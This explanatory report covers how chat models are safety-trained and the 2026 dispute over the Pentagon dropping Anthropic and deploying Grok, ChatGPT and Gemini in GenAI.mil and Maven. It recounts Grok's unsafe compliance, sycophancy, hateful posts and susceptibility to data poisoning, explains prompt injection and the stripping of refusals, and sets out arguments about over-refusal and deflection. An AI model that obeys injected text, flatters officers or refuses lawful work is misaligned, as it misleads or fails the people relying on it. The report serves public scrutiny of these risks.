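# Risks of deploying a chat model with weak safety training in high-stakes military systems

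## How chat models are safety-trained and where the US military uses them

A chat model is a large language model, a program that generates text piece by piece, which its developer has trained further to answer questions and follow instructions. The best-known American ones are OpenAI's ChatGPT, Anthropic's Claude, Google's Gemini and xAI's Grok. The US military has used such models since 2024 and now runs several. Some help staff with paperwork, while others run inside Maven, a system that helps officers sort intelligence and pick out targets.

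Developers train chat models to different standards of safety. Safety training teaches a model what to decline, when to warn or ask, and whose instructions to trust. A weakly trained model, meaning one with little safety training, may be as good as its rivals at analysis or coding. The worry about such a model is unsafe compliance, in which it carries out a request it should have declined, questioned or passed to a person. The opposite worry is that a refusal, an answer in which the model declines on grounds of safety or policy, will block a request that a soldier had good reason to make. Both worries were part of the public dispute of 2026, in which the Pentagon dropped Anthropic, which insisted on limits to military use, and turned to OpenAI, Google and xAI.

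### From raw text to a model that refuses

A developer first pretrains the model on trillions of tokens (words or pieces of words) from web pages, books and program code. Pretraining adjusts the model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine its output, so that the model assigns a high probability to each token given the ones before it. Mathematically, this lowers the average of $-\log p(x_t \mid x_1, \dots, x_{t-1})$, where $x_t$ is the token at position $t$. This training objective does not account for harm, permission or rank.

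Pretraining produces a base model, which continues whatever text it is given. Given a question about artillery, it may answer, or it may add more questions, as if continuing an exam paper. It sometimes refuses a request, because the web contains many examples of people and chatbots refusing things, but it does not do so reliably. It also has no reliable way to tell an instruction from a quotation, because it processes both the user's words and the contents of a pasted document as preceding text. Developers can do some safety work at this stage by removing material from the training data, such as text about nerve agents. This limits what the model knows but does little to change how it handles requests.

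Next the developer trains the model on example conversations in which an assistant behaves as the developer wants. People write these, or increasingly other models do. The model still learns to predict the next token, but usually only for the assistant's words. This is the first stage that includes many refusals. Some examples pair a request for a nerve-agent recipe with an answer that declines and explains why. Others pair an ambiguous request with a clarifying question, or a risky but legitimate request with help and a warning. The model learns the pattern and applies it to requests the examples don't cover, but it can apply it too broadly. After training on many refusals about explosives, a model may also decline a military engineer's question about clearing a minefield, because the requests use similar words.

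Examples show the model one good answer at a time. They are a poor way to teach degrees of better and worse, so developers add training on ratings. The model writes two answers to the same prompt $x$, and a rater marks one as better, $y_w$, and the other as worse, $y_l$. From many thousands of such pairs the developer fits a second model, the reward model, which gives every answer a score $r(x,y)$. Fitting means lowering

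$$-\log \sigma\big(r(x,y_w)-r(x,y_l)\big), \qquad \sigma(z)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-z}},$$

so that the gap between two scores predicts the rater's choice. A gap of zero predicts a coin toss; a gap of two predicts that the rater will prefer the higher-scoring answer about 88% of the time. Then the developer trains the chat model $\pi$ by reinforcement learning, a method of trial and reward, to maximise

$$\mathbb{E}\big[r(x,y)\big]-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\big).$$

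The second term penalizes the model for drifting from $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$, the model before this stage, and $\beta$ sets the penalty's strength. Without this penalty, the model tends to produce odd, badly written answers that score well.

How safe this training makes a model depends almost entirely on what the raters reward. The model will seldom refuse if raters are told to favour direct answers to any question, and will refuse often, sometimes absurdly, if they mark down every hint of danger. Musk pitched Grok as an alternative to what he called "woke AI" from his rivals, according to Michigan Public's *Pentagon is embracing Musk's Grok AI chatbot as it draws global outcry*. That is some evidence of the manner he wanted Grok to have, but little evidence of how much safety training it received, which has to be measured.

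Human ratings are slow and inconsistent, and developers have partly replaced them with written rules. In Anthropic's method, constitutional AI, the model criticises and rewrites its own answers using a list of principles, and a model rather than a person then judges which of two answers fits the principles better. OpenAI has trained some of its models to recall the text of its safety policies and reason from it before answering. Written rules are useful to a military buyer, who can read them and object to specific ones. But the rules affect the model only through training, so its behaviour can still differ from what they require.

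The same training also teaches a model whose instructions to follow. The developer builds training conversations in which instructions conflict and rewards the model for following the right party. The operator's standing instructions normally outrank the user's, and text the model reads in a web page or an intercepted message carries no authority. A model that has not learned this is open to prompt injection, in which somebody hides instructions in material the model will read and the model obeys them as if they came from its user. Safety training therefore covers more than reluctance to discuss dangerous topics. A developer could train a model to answer every question a commander asks and still train it hard against taking orders from a captured document.

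Since about 2024, developers have also trained their models with long runs of reinforcement learning on tasks whose results a program can check, such as coding problems. Much of the recent gain in ability comes from this training. It rewards the model for finishing the task, so a model that declines or stops to ask a question gets no reward unless the developer deliberately includes cases where stopping is the right answer. A developer can therefore build a very capable model with weak safety training without intending to make it reckless.

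After training, a chat model's tendencies to refuse, warn and trust are stored in the same weights as its knowledge of grammar and geography, so there is no separate safety component that an engineer could remove. These tendencies are statistical, and the same request in different words may get a different answer.

### Four things that people call guardrails

Much of the confusion in the public argument comes from the word "guardrails", which can mean limits built into a model or limits written into a contract. The military blogger CDR Salamander (2026), in *Understand Anthropic vs. Department of War*, quotes a Reuters report that the Pentagon pressed Anthropic to remove safety guardrails from Claude, which suggests changing the model. Vincent (2026), in *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal*, describes the same dispute as one over contractual guardrails. The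 parties were negotiating the contract.

Trained behaviour is the behaviour that the stages above build into the model's weights. If the model is closed, meaning the developer keeps the weights private, only the developer can change this behaviour, unless it lets customers train the model further. A proper change requires new training data, another training run and another round of tests, which together take at least days and often months. Customers who hold the weights, or who can train the model through the developer's service, can change its behaviour much more easily. Researchers have removed most refusals from models with a few hundred training examples. Customers who can only send requests cannot change the trained behaviour, though clever wording sometimes gets around it.

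A runtime filter is separate software that reads the model's inputs or outputs and blocks some of them. Whoever runs the servers can loosen it or switch it off in minutes without changing the model. On a military network, that may be the developer, a cloud company, a contractor or the department itself. Restrictions on access can also be changed without retraining the model. After Grok's image tool caused an outcry in January 2026 by producing sexualised pictures of people without their consent, the company limited image generation to paying users, Michigan Public reported.

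The operator can also place a system prompt, a set of standing instructions, before every conversation. It is ordinary text that the operator can rewrite quickly. The model prioritizes these instructions only to the extent that it was trained to. Small changes to them can have large effects. In July 2025, Grok posted racist and antisemitic comments and called itself "MechaHitler" after an update (Albon, 2025, *Pentagon taps four commercial tech firms to expand military use of AI*). xAI publicly blamed instructions upstream of the underlying model, not the model itself.

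The usage policy consists of the developer's contractual rules on what customers may do. It changes when the parties sign new terms, and it has no effect on the model's outputs. A developer enforces it by noticing a breach and then complaining, suing or cutting off service, which is hard when the model runs on a classified network whose traffic the developer may not see. Anthropic's two disputed limits were part of its usage policy. The company had loosened its terms for national security customers but kept contractual bans on "lethal autonomous warfare" and "mass surveillance of Americans", according to the court opinion as reported in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026).

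The Pentagon instead set a standard of "all lawful uses", under which the law sets the limits rather than the developer's usage policy. The government can also set stricter limits on itself than the law does. In late 2024, the Biden administration directed national security agencies to use more advanced AI but prohibited some uses, including any system that would automate the deployment of nuclear weapons. As of January 2026, it was unclear whether those prohibitions were still in effect, according to Michigan Public.

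A contract's usage terms are weak evidence of how strongly a model was safety-trained, because signing a contract does not change the model. If Anthropic had accepted the "all lawful uses" clause, Claude would have kept refusing the same requests until someone retrained it. Grok likewise did not become more or less compliant on the day xAI accepted the clause.

Officials have also treated contractual limits and trained behaviour as one issue, perhaps with reason. Axios' *Pentagon threatens to cut off Anthropic in AI safeguards dispute* (2026) reports that a senior administration official objected both to negotiating individual uses with the company, which is a contractual matter, and to having Claude "unexpectedly block certain applications", which concerns the model or a filter around it. In a January speech covered by Michigan Public, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth similarly spoke of rejecting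 models "that won't allow you to fight wars" and said he wanted systems without ideological constraints on lawful military applications. The Taiwanese journalist 吳 (2026) summarises BBC reporting in *不配合「所有合法用途」 美國防部「完全停用」Anthropic Claude AI工具* and interprets the "all lawful uses" standard broadly, as forbidding the company to add either moral or technical limits of its own. On that reading, the clause would also cover trained behaviour, and a vendor would have to retrain a model that refused a lawful order.

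Vendors can also supply a government version of a model, with settings, filters or training that may differ from the public product's. Tests of the public Grok or ChatGPT are then only indirect evidence about the model a soldier uses. The strength of that evidence depends on which of the four layers the vendor changed. Changing only the system prompt and filters leaves the weights, and the tendencies learned in training, the same. But a retrained model may be safer or less safe than tests of the public version suggest.

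### Three degrees of military use

In desk work, people use a chat model as an assistant. A person types a request, and nothing happens until that person acts on the answer or copies it somewhere. The Pentagon's platform for this is GenAI.mil, a web portal it opened in December 2025 with Google's Gemini. The department plans to offer the portal to more than three million service members, civilian employees and contractors. *Pentagon gives 3 million workers access to special ChatGPT and Grok versions* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that, by the department's count, the portal had 1.7 million users by the end of August 2026.

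The official limits on GenAI.mil concern data. ChatGPT and Grok are cleared there for Impact Level 5, the department's grade for cloud systems that hold sensitive but unclassified information. Tucker (2026) reports in *The US military gets its own ChatGPT today* that ChatGPT was approved for unclassified work after months of security testing. The department lists planning, policy, logistics and administration as uses for ChatGPT Mil, the version on the portal. A person familiar with OpenAI's work told Vincent that staff can use it for repeatable chores such as filling out travel forms. According to Quiroz-Gutierrez, OpenAI's version keeps the department's data inside its own environment and does not train on it. The department's announcement gives market research by procurement staff and supply-chain management by logisticians as example uses of Grok for Government, and refers more broadly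 to carrying out missions "faster and with greater precision".

Some reports add that the GenAI.mil versions are barred from use in combat or targeting, but this is unconfirmed. The documented data limit already prevents some of these uses, since live targeting normally draws on classified intelligence, which a portal with Impact Level 5 clearance is not allowed to hold. But it still permits some uses that a restriction on purpose would prevent. The department lists planning and logistics among its uses, and an officer can ask many questions about tactics or weapons without entering classified information.

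A decision-support system is software that ranks, recommends or plans for a commander, who makes the decision. Maven is the main American example. It grew out of a 2017 Pentagon project to apply image recognition to drone footage. The contractor Palantir builds the current version, the Maven Smart System, which shows many streams of intelligence on one screen. According to BBC reporting summarised by 吳, Claude was used in Maven to organise satellite pictures, drone video and other visual material, help identify possible military targets, and support research and intelligence gathering.

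The person remains in charge in such a system but sees less of the exchange with the model than the clerk does. The clerk wrote the question and can judge the answer against it. An officer who looks at a ranked list may not know what the software asked the model, which material the model left out, or whether its answer included caveats before the software reduced it to a score. A warning from the model helps only if the designers built the software to pass it on. A refusal may show up as an error message or a blank field.

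An agent with tool access is a model that can call other software, so its output has effects without anyone retyping it. It can query a database, send a message or change a file, then read the result before its next step. When the Pentagon signed up four AI companies in July 2025, its stated purpose was to develop agentic workflows for national security missions. Albon listed intelligence analysis, campaigning, logistics and data collection as areas where the department had said it wanted to use AI.

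It is hard to tell how far the department has got with AI agents. In *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026), one official complained that GenAI.mil had no API access (the connection that lets other programs send requests to a model), could not be used to build agents, and did not connect to the office inbox. The official was paying for Claude at home and estimated that 20 minutes of work with it took four hours on government systems. Yet the photograph at the top of the article shows the department's GenAI.mil task force training sailors in Hawaii to build AI agents in July 2026. Perhaps some commands got the tools before others, or perhaps the task force's "agents" were templates inside the portal with no connection to other systems. Either explanation is consistent with GenAI.mil still being mostly a desk assistant in September 2026, but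 we can't infer anything from them about agents on classified networks.

The same model can be used to different degrees in different systems. Grok's arrival on GenAI.mil and its presence in Maven are separate facts with separate risks, and news reports about one do not establish anything about the other.

### Contracts and the break with Anthropic, 2024 to March 2026

According to 吳, Anthropic's Claude became the first advanced model to handle classified work for the US government in 2024. Axios' *Pentagon threatens Anthropic punishment* (2026) reports that a company spokesperson repeated this claim during the dispute. In November 2024, the National Security Agency, which is responsible for the security of the government's most sensitive networks, carried out a review that covered Grok's security. The Pentagon still gave xAI a contract eight months later.

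That contract was one of four that the Pentagon's Chief Digital and AI Office announced on 14 July 2025, with Google, xAI, Anthropic and OpenAI. Each was worth up to $200 million. xAI unveiled its Grok for Government product line straight afterwards, within days of the "MechaHitler" posts. Later documents use other names for the company behind Grok. Quiroz-Gutierrez calls it SpaceXAI, and the Pentagon's August 2026 notice lists the model as a product of Starshield AI.

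GenAI.mil opened hastily on 9 December 2025. Quiroz-Gutierrez, citing earlier DefenseScoop reporting, writes that staff saw a pop-up reading "I want YOU to use AI" and that some had not heard of the platform before. In January 2026 Hegseth, speaking at Musk's SpaceX, promised that Grok would go live inside the Pentagon later that month and that the leading models would soon be on every classified and unclassified network. Malaysia and Indonesia had just blocked Grok over the image scandal. The Pentagon did not immediately answer questions about Grok's problems. Also in January, Hegseth ordered the department to put "any lawful use" language into its AI contracts.

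That order reopened terms Anthropic had already settled. By mid-February, months of negotiation had gone badly, and the company held to its two exceptions, the mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons. According to 吳, it reasoned that current models are too unreliable for fully autonomous weapons and could endanger American troops as well as civilians, and that mass surveillance could violate citizens' rights. The department argued that the armed forces and the law should decide what is lawful, and that a private company should not insert its own standards into the chain of command. A source told Axios that senior defence officials had been frustrated with Anthropic for some time and welcomed a public fight. xAI, by contrast, accepted all lawful uses for Grok in February.

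According to the court opinion, Hegseth met Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, on 24 February and gave the company until 27 February to accept. Anthropic refused on 26 February. About an hour before the deadline, President Trump told the federal government to stop using Anthropic's products. Shortly after the deadline, Hegseth announced he was labelling the company a supply-chain risk. His post, which appears in Michigan Public's *President Trump bans U.S. government from using Anthropic* (2026), claimed that no military contractor could do any business with Anthropic.

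Hegseth signed the formal determination a few days later, on 3 March. On 6 March the department's chief information officer ordered Anthropic's products removed "as soon as practical" and within 180 days (by 2 September). Fortune's *pentagon officially defines anthropic as supply chain risk* (2026) called the designation unprecedented, and 吳 notes that the government usually reserves the label for firms with ties to foreign adversaries. The formal restriction was narrower than Hegseth's post. According to Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026), it covered the military's own use of Claude and contractors' use of it on Pentagon work.

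### New models in, Claude out

The department took most of the year to replace Claude. In early June it was still testing models from OpenAI, Google and xAI as substitutes on classified systems, according to Tech Times' *The Pentagon Is Racing to Replace Anthropic's Claude* (2026). On 31 August Grok and ChatGPT joined Gemini on GenAI.mil, seven months after the date Hegseth had promised for Grok.

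On 10 September Emil Michael, the under secretary of defense for research and engineering, told reporters that about 90% of the classified work had moved to other models, that all the Maven work had moved "months ago", and that the rest would follow by the end of the month. He said it had been a mistake to rely on a single model, whoever made it. According to Michael, Maven users liked the newer versions of ChatGPT better than Claude and found Grok "way faster than both of them". Vincent reported these remarks without supporting figures, and Michael was a leading party to the dispute. The remarks still matter because they indicate that Grok is used inside the targeting system as well as on the office portal. The only merits Michael mentioned were speed and popularity, which don't measure whether a model is right or how it handles a request it ought to question.

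The BBC's reporting is hard to reconcile with Michael's dates. On 5 October it reported that the Pentagon had stopped using Anthropic's tools, a story Prensa Libre published in Spanish as *El Pentágono deja de utilizar las herramientas de IA de Anthropic* (2026). According to 吳's summary, several of the BBC's sources said Claude had remained in use until early October for work of this kind, including military operations against Iran. A former defence official told the BBC that such systems are not plug-and-play and that removing Claude would be painful. Maven may have switched its main functions in the summer while related systems kept Claude for longer, or "months ago" may have overstated how early the switch happened. Either way, the removal took about a month longer than the 180-day order allowed.

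In mid-October Palantir's technology chief, Shyam Sankar, also said on CBS that the Pentagon no longer used Anthropic's models and that the change had not disturbed operations. Belfiore (2026), in *Palantir affirme que le Pentagone n'utilise plus les modèles d'Anthropic*, points out that Sankar was speaking as a supplier to the military. The first claim is well supported, since Pentagon officials also confirmed it to the BBC. The claim that operations were not disturbed comes from Palantir, which has a contract to protect.

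### The court cases

Anthropic sued in two courts because the department had relied on two separate legal powers. On 27 August 2026, Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco ruled for the company and permanently blocked one of the designations. According to CNN passages quoted by CDR Salamander, she found that the government had violated the First Amendment's protection of speech by retaliating against Anthropic, and had denied it the procedure that the Fifth Amendment requires. Law360's *Anthropic Judge Rejects Trump's Nat'l Security 'Blank Check'* summarizes her ruling as finding that the designation rested on no credible threat and punished the company for publicly criticizing the administration's position in the negotiations.

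The other designation rested on the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018, and challenges to it go straight to the federal appeals court in Washington, the D.C. Circuit. Michael had called this the more important case and said the court was more attuned to national security. On 25 September a three-judge panel upheld the designation 2–1, with Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissenting. Defense News' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) described the ruling as a victory for Trump and the Pentagon. Judge Gregory Katsas, joined by Judge Neomi Rao, held that the department had ample support for concluding that continued integration of Claude was a national-security risk under the statute.

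On 13 October Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026), Anthropic argues in its petition that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, even when nobody has shown hostility or bad motive. It also argues that Hegseth skipped the notice and chance to respond that Congress required, and that the ruling conflicts with Lin's. The Pentagon declined to comment on pending litigation.

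The petition was still open on 20 November, when Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, predicted that the full court would probably take the case, citing three major cases since 2018 in which it had reversed rulings in favour of the executive. The forecast rests on a short record. Going into December 2026, Anthropic had won one judgment and lost another, and the loss was enough to keep Claude out. A win on rehearing would lift the exclusion, but it would not oblige the Pentagon to buy Claude again or to accept anyone else's usage policy.

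## The case for keeping weakly trained models out

Grok's critics argue that the armed forces should keep a weakly trained model out of serious work, however capable it is and whatever the contract allows. They draw partly on material from inside the government: reviewers at the National Security Agency (NSA), an AI team at the General Services Administration (GSA), which buys goods and services for federal agencies, and Matthew Johnson, formerly the Pentagon's chief of responsible AI. The view's main public advocates are Senator Elizabeth Warren, a Democrat on the Armed Services Committee, and J.B. Branch, a lawyer at the advocacy group Public Citizen.

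None of them has written out the whole argument, and the government reviewers may accept only parts of it. Put together from what each has said, it runs:

1. Developers differ in how much safety training they give their models, and xAI gives less than its rivals.
2. Thin safety training produces a general habit of unsafe compliance, which the developer can't cure by patching one scandal at a time.
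3. The habit survives in the government version.
4. In military work the habit does more harm than anyone should accept.

The argument needs all four. If developers trained their models about equally, for example, there would be no reason to single out Grok.

### What the government reviewers reportedly found

Neither agency has published its findings, and Johnson's memos are internal. Nearly everything public about them comes from a Wall Street Journal article that relied partly on unnamed officials and was published on 27 February 2026, the day of Anthropic's deadline. Other outlets and Warren then repeated its claims, so their agreement isn't independent confirmation.

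Public Citizen's *Federal Officials Are Right to Warn About Grok Safety* reports that GSA officials warned that Grok was overly compliant, open to manipulation and possibly out of line with government ethics standards. The agency also thought the model was too sycophantic, meaning too ready to tell users what they want to hear, according to Wilkins in *Government Insiders Concerned by Musk’s Erratic and Sycophantic Grok Being Deployed*. The New Republic's *Trump Team Finally Realizes Elon Musk’s Grok Chatbot Is a Disaster* reports that the agency's head, Ed Forst, took the matter to the White House, and that the president's chief of staff, Susie Wiles, called a senior xAI executive. It also reports that agencies are using Grok less and less, except to play the villain in war games.

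The GSA report describes Grok as "overly compliant," which is close to saying that it complies with unsafe requests, so the report is the critics' best support from inside the government. But the public accounts include no test questions or scores, so outsiders can't judge what standard Grok fell short of or by how much.

The GSA had reached a more favourable conclusion a few months earlier, in September 2025, when it agreed to offer Grok to federal agencies for 42 cents. According to an official in FedScoop's *xAI strikes GSA deal for Grok after weeks of speculation*, the agency's AI safety team had tested Grok 3 and Grok 4 for systematic bias and tried to reproduce the antisemitic answers of that July. The team passed its results to the chief data officer's office, which decided that agencies could use Grok 4 within the team's guidelines. Grok was still missing from USAi, the GSA's platform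 for trying out models, though a spokesperson said a model's absence should not be read as a final decision. The two assessments may not conflict, because a model can pass a test for bias and still defer too easily to its users. Alternatively, the testers and the officials who signed the deal may have disagreed.

A classified NSA review in late 2024 found that Grok had particular security concerns that other models did not, according to the Journal, as quoted by Warren. The New Republic reports that the review rated Grok a bigger security risk than Claude. This comparison comes from an expert agency with no commercial stake, but it is old, since xAI's current model at the time was Grok 2. "Security" could also refer to software flaws or data handling, which have little to do with what a model learned to refuse.

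People who had reviewed Grok in the government setting told the Journal that recent tests showed it was more susceptible than other models to data poisoning, in which someone plants false material in the data a model learns from or draws on. If they described the tests correctly, this is the only reported finding that applies directly to Grok as the government runs it.

Johnson's warnings carry weight because of his job. According to a biography from the National Cryptologic Foundation, his division built the tools for assessing the Pentagon's AI and led its red teaming of frontier models (deliberately attacking a model to find out how it fails). He reportedly circulated memos about Grok's safety problems and then stepped down, in part because he thought safety and governance had become an afterthought. That complaint has some support. Defense One (2026) reports that the department's January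 2026 strategy ordered officials to remove "blockers" and counted "responsible AI" among them. The resignation is better evidence about the department's priorities than about Grok, since Johnson's findings about the model would be in the memos.

### Scandals as evidence of a habit

The rest of the critics' evidence comes from Grok's public record. In a letter to Hegseth dated 15 March, Warren (2026) listed advice Grok had given on committing murders and terrorist attacks, its antisemitic posts, and an estimate that it had made more than three million sexual images, over 23,000 of them of children. In *The Trump Administration's Grok Dilemma*, Branch (2026) attributes such episodes to design choices. Musk marketed Grok as willing to answer "spicy" questions that other models would not, and in February 2025 he invited users to post its most "unhinged" output.

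After Grok praised Hitler in July 2025, Musk said the model had been "too compliant to user prompts". His diagnosis supports the critics' case, because a model with that disposition could plausibly tell an officer what the officer wants to hear as readily as it gave social media users the shocking answers they wanted.

xAI and Musk have mostly answered that the incidents were separate faults. Musk said that Grok generates images only at a user's request, that "adversarial hacking" of prompts can produce unexpected results, and that the company fixes such bugs at once. He also said he knew of no naked images of minors that Grok had made. Branch replies, in *The Case for Suspending Grok’s Federal Deployment*, that a system whose safeguards users can predictably get around is not under control, whoever typed the request. He adds that independent tests still found the problem on Grok's website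 and app after xAI had announced new safeguards.

The incidents are good evidence that xAI released products with weak protections, but weaker evidence of a single tendency in the model's weights. The sexualised pictures came from an image tool, whose training and filters may differ from those of the text model that would summarise intelligence. Warren's letter also cites hundreds of thousands of private Grok conversations that appeared in Google's search results, but they appeared there because of how a website published shared chats, which safety training would not have prevented.

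The July 2025 posts are harder to classify. The system prompt had apparently told Grok not to "shy away" from certain claims, and xAI later removed that line. The company can fairly say that it found and fixed the cause, but critics can answer that such a line would not have led a well-trained model to praise Hitler. Both may be right, and systematic tests of the text model are needed to determine how general the behavior is.

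### The government version

xAI has promised the government something different from the public Grok. When it announced Grok for Government in July 2025, it said it would build custom models for national security customers and offer models that could safely work in classified settings, according to Engadget's *xAI starts offering Grok to US government agencies*. Vincent describes the version on GenAI.mil as a Grok model tailored for federal use, and the Pentagon's own release, issued under its new name, the Department of War, presents it as engineered for secure use.

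The model's Impact Level 5 clearance is relevant to one of Warren's concerns, leaks of sensitive data, but it doesn't measure whether the model questions a bad request. Neither xAI nor the Pentagon has said publicly whether the tailoring changed the weights or only the settings around them, and spokespeople for xAI and SpaceX did not respond when Vincent asked for comment at the launch. SecureWorld (2026) wrote that the military version may really differ, or it may carry the same risks "behind a government login page".

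Critics think the vendor should have to settle that doubt before deployment. In AI Now Institute's *Experts worry about transparency, unforeseen risks as DOD forges ahead*, Heidy Khlaaf, an AI safety engineer at the institute, a research group critical of the industry, says that defence has had rigorous processes since the 1980s for showing that a new technology is safe and effective, and that the department was adopting AI without them. She goes further than Warren or Branch and argues that, on the published test results, none of the four companies' commercial models would be likely to meet the usual thresholds for critical military support. That would count against Claude as well as Grok, and safety training would be only one of several things to check.

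### Targeting, testing and Warren's letters

A chatbot that flatters a member of the public usually does limited damage, but critics argue that the same flaw is more dangerous in military use because the output can feed into targeting decisions. For example, an officer who already believes that a building is a weapons store might ask a model to assemble the evidence. A model with good safety training might add that the imagery is two years old and that a school has since opened next door. An overly compliant model would give only the supporting evidence, and in a system like Maven the officer may see only that the building is ranked highly.

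MeriTalk's *Sen. Warren Questions Pentagon’s Use of Musk’s Grok AI* reports that Warren warned in a September 2025 letter that Grok "could harm DoD's strategic decision-making". Her March letter was more specific and contained ten questions. She asked whether the Pentagon planned to put Grok into critical operational systems and, if so, which safeguards would stop it from causing or contributing to mistaken targeting decisions. She also asked whether Grok had gone through the normal test and evaluation for defence purchases, what the testing had consisted of, and whether the department had made xAI address the concerns of the GSA, the NSA and the former chief of responsible AI. She asked for answers by 30 March, unclassified as far as possible.

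The Pentagon appears not to have answered, at least in public. On 6 July, after the department had signed agreements with eight companies for its classified networks, Warren (2026) wrote to Hegseth again and complained of the department's "continued refusal" to give Congress or the public answers. The letter refers to one she sent on 23 March about the Anthropic dispute and doesn't mention the Grok letter, so it doesn't directly prove that the Grok questions went unanswered. But it raises many of the same issues. Warren asked whether the department used AI at any stage of target selection, how it checked the accuracy of AI-generated targeting information, and what tests it ran to compare models from different companies. She would have had little reason to ask if she already had good answers.

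Her new deadline was 20 July. *Trump's AI use to inform military operations questioned by House duo* (Wilkinson, 2026) reports that on 29 October the senior Democrats on two House committees were still asking for a closed-door briefing on vendor contracts and cybersecurity safeguards. The department may have tested Grok thoroughly and kept the results classified. When it announced the eight agreements in May, the evidence of success it gave was that more than 1.3 million staff had written tens of millions of prompts in five months, which does not measure targeting errors.

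### Do federal rules already require suspension?

Branch argues that the government needs no new law to stop using Grok, because its own rules already require it to. The central rule is the White House budget office's April 2025 memorandum M-25-21, *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (Vought, 2025). The memorandum defines AI as "high-impact" when its output is a principal basis for decisions with a significant effect on people's rights or safety, even if a person oversees the decision. Agencies must test high-impact systems before using them, write an impact assessment, monitor results and keep suitable human oversight. They must safely discontinue any use that doesn't comply.

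Branch concludes from this that approval is never permanent and that agencies must review it when new evidence of serious risk appears. He counts Grok's record as such evidence and says xAI has not shown robust safety testing that outsiders can verify, so he argues that agencies should suspend Grok until a full review is done. *The US Government's Use of Elon Musk's Grok AI* (2025) also cites an executive order that requires government AI to be truth-seeking and ideologically neutral. The president's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, conceded in the Senate that Grok's antisemitic answers were not truth-seeking or accurate. Branch responds to likely objections by arguing that suspending one product would not make America lose its lead in AI, and that judging a vendor's reliability is not censorship of its politics.

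The argument is persuasive for civilian agencies, but the memorandum is narrower than Branch suggests. Its duty to discontinue applies only to particular high-impact uses, so it probably doesn't cover a clerk who drafts emails with Grok. Branch's most concrete example is the Energy Department's trial of Grok at Lawrence Livermore, a nuclear weapons laboratory. The department's inventory listed the testing and impact assessment as still in progress. But the memorandum exempts small, certified pilot programmes from the minimum practices, and Branch calls this trial a pilot. An agency's chief AI officer can also waive a requirement that would create an unacceptable obstacle to critical operations.

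The largest gap is in military use. M-25-21 does not cover AI used as a component of a National Security System, a legal category that includes intelligence, command and control, weapons, and systems that handle classified information. Its companion memorandum on procurement has the same exemption, as the law firm Hunton notes in *OMB Issues Revised Policies on AI Use and Procurement by Federal Agencies*. Branch's argument may therefore apply to some of the office work on GenAI.mil, but not to Maven. Vought's memorandum refers agencies to other policies for national security systems, including the Pentagon's own responsible AI strategy. Johnson's office handled those policies, and the January strategy treated "responsible AI" as an obstacle.

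### Which premises can be tested

Researchers can test whether developers' models differ in safety training, at least as far as the differences show in behaviour, by giving each model the same dangerous requests and counting the refusals. They can also test whether unsafe compliance is a general tendency by checking whether the models that refuse least are also the easiest to manipulate and the least likely to question a bad order. Only the Pentagon, its contractors and xAI can test whether that tendency persists in the government version, which is the model soldiers actually use.

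The claim about military stakes is partly empirical. Simulations and records of real use could show how often a compliant answer leads to a worse decision, and how often an officer or other software catches the problem first. How much of that risk to accept is a value judgement that depends on the alternatives. Branch argues that governance isn't a matter of comparing models, because flaws in other models don't excuse Grok's. But a commander who gives up Grok will use another model or none, and either choice has its own dangers.

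## The case that refusals are the greater danger

Pentagon leaders worry more about the opposite failure, in which a model declines a lawful request while troops wait for the answer. EdgeRunner AI, a veteran-founded company that trains its own models for the armed forces, shares this worry and has made the most detailed technical argument. xAI has supported this view mainly by agreeing in February 2026 to allow all lawful uses in classified systems. It did not respond to questions for Axios' *Musk's xAI and Pentagon reach deal to use Grok in classified systems* (2026).

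The argument has four premises. Soldiers ask legitimate questions about violence, and civilian models refuse to answer many of them. A refusal in an emergency can cost lives. Elected governments and the law, not vendors, should decide what an army may do. And a vendor's hidden restrictions make a weapon system unpredictable, even if each restriction is sensible by itself.

### Legitimate questions about violence

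FitzGerald, Bates and colleagues (2026), who work at EdgeRunner, argue in *Measuring and Eliminating Refusals in Military Large Language Models* that military action is inherently violent and that troops have to understand terrorist tactics to defend against them. An officer who guards a base might ask how attackers have got truck bombs past checkpoints, and a terrorist could ask the same question. A developer that serves the public can't see who is asking, so it has some reason to train its model to decline, but in an army nearly everyone who asks has a good reason.

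The consumer version of ChatGPT also refused to help a reporter prioritise drone strikes, according to The Intercept's *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* (2026). Ranking targets is routine work for a targeting staff and can be entirely lawful. If the public ChatGPT were put into Maven unchanged, it would probably fail at part of the job.

On a benchmark of questions that EdgeRunner's veterans expected models to refuse, the worst model refused 98.2% of them. FitzGerald and colleagues also count deflections, in which a model offers generalities or changes the subject. Deflections may be worse than refusals, because a tired officer can mistake a vague answer for a complete one.

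EdgeRunner's founder, Tyler Saltsman, also objects that consumer models tend to flatter users, even when the users are wrong. In Defense One's *Startup debuts agentic AI assistant for war* (2026), he argues that this is a national security problem and an even bigger risk for the military. Grok's critics make a similar complaint about Grok. Saltsman has a commercial interest in the argument, since his company sells WarClaw, an agent trained on curated military data that can run offline.

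### A refusal in the middle of an operation

Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, traces his alarm to the January 2026 raid that captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro. Afterwards, Anthropic asked Palantir whether the military had used its AI in the operation. Fortune (2026) reports that Anthropic called the inquiry routine, while the Pentagon and Palantir took it as a possible threat to their access. Michael recalled wondering what would happen if "some refusal happened for the next fight like this one" and left troops at risk, and he took the question to Hegseth.

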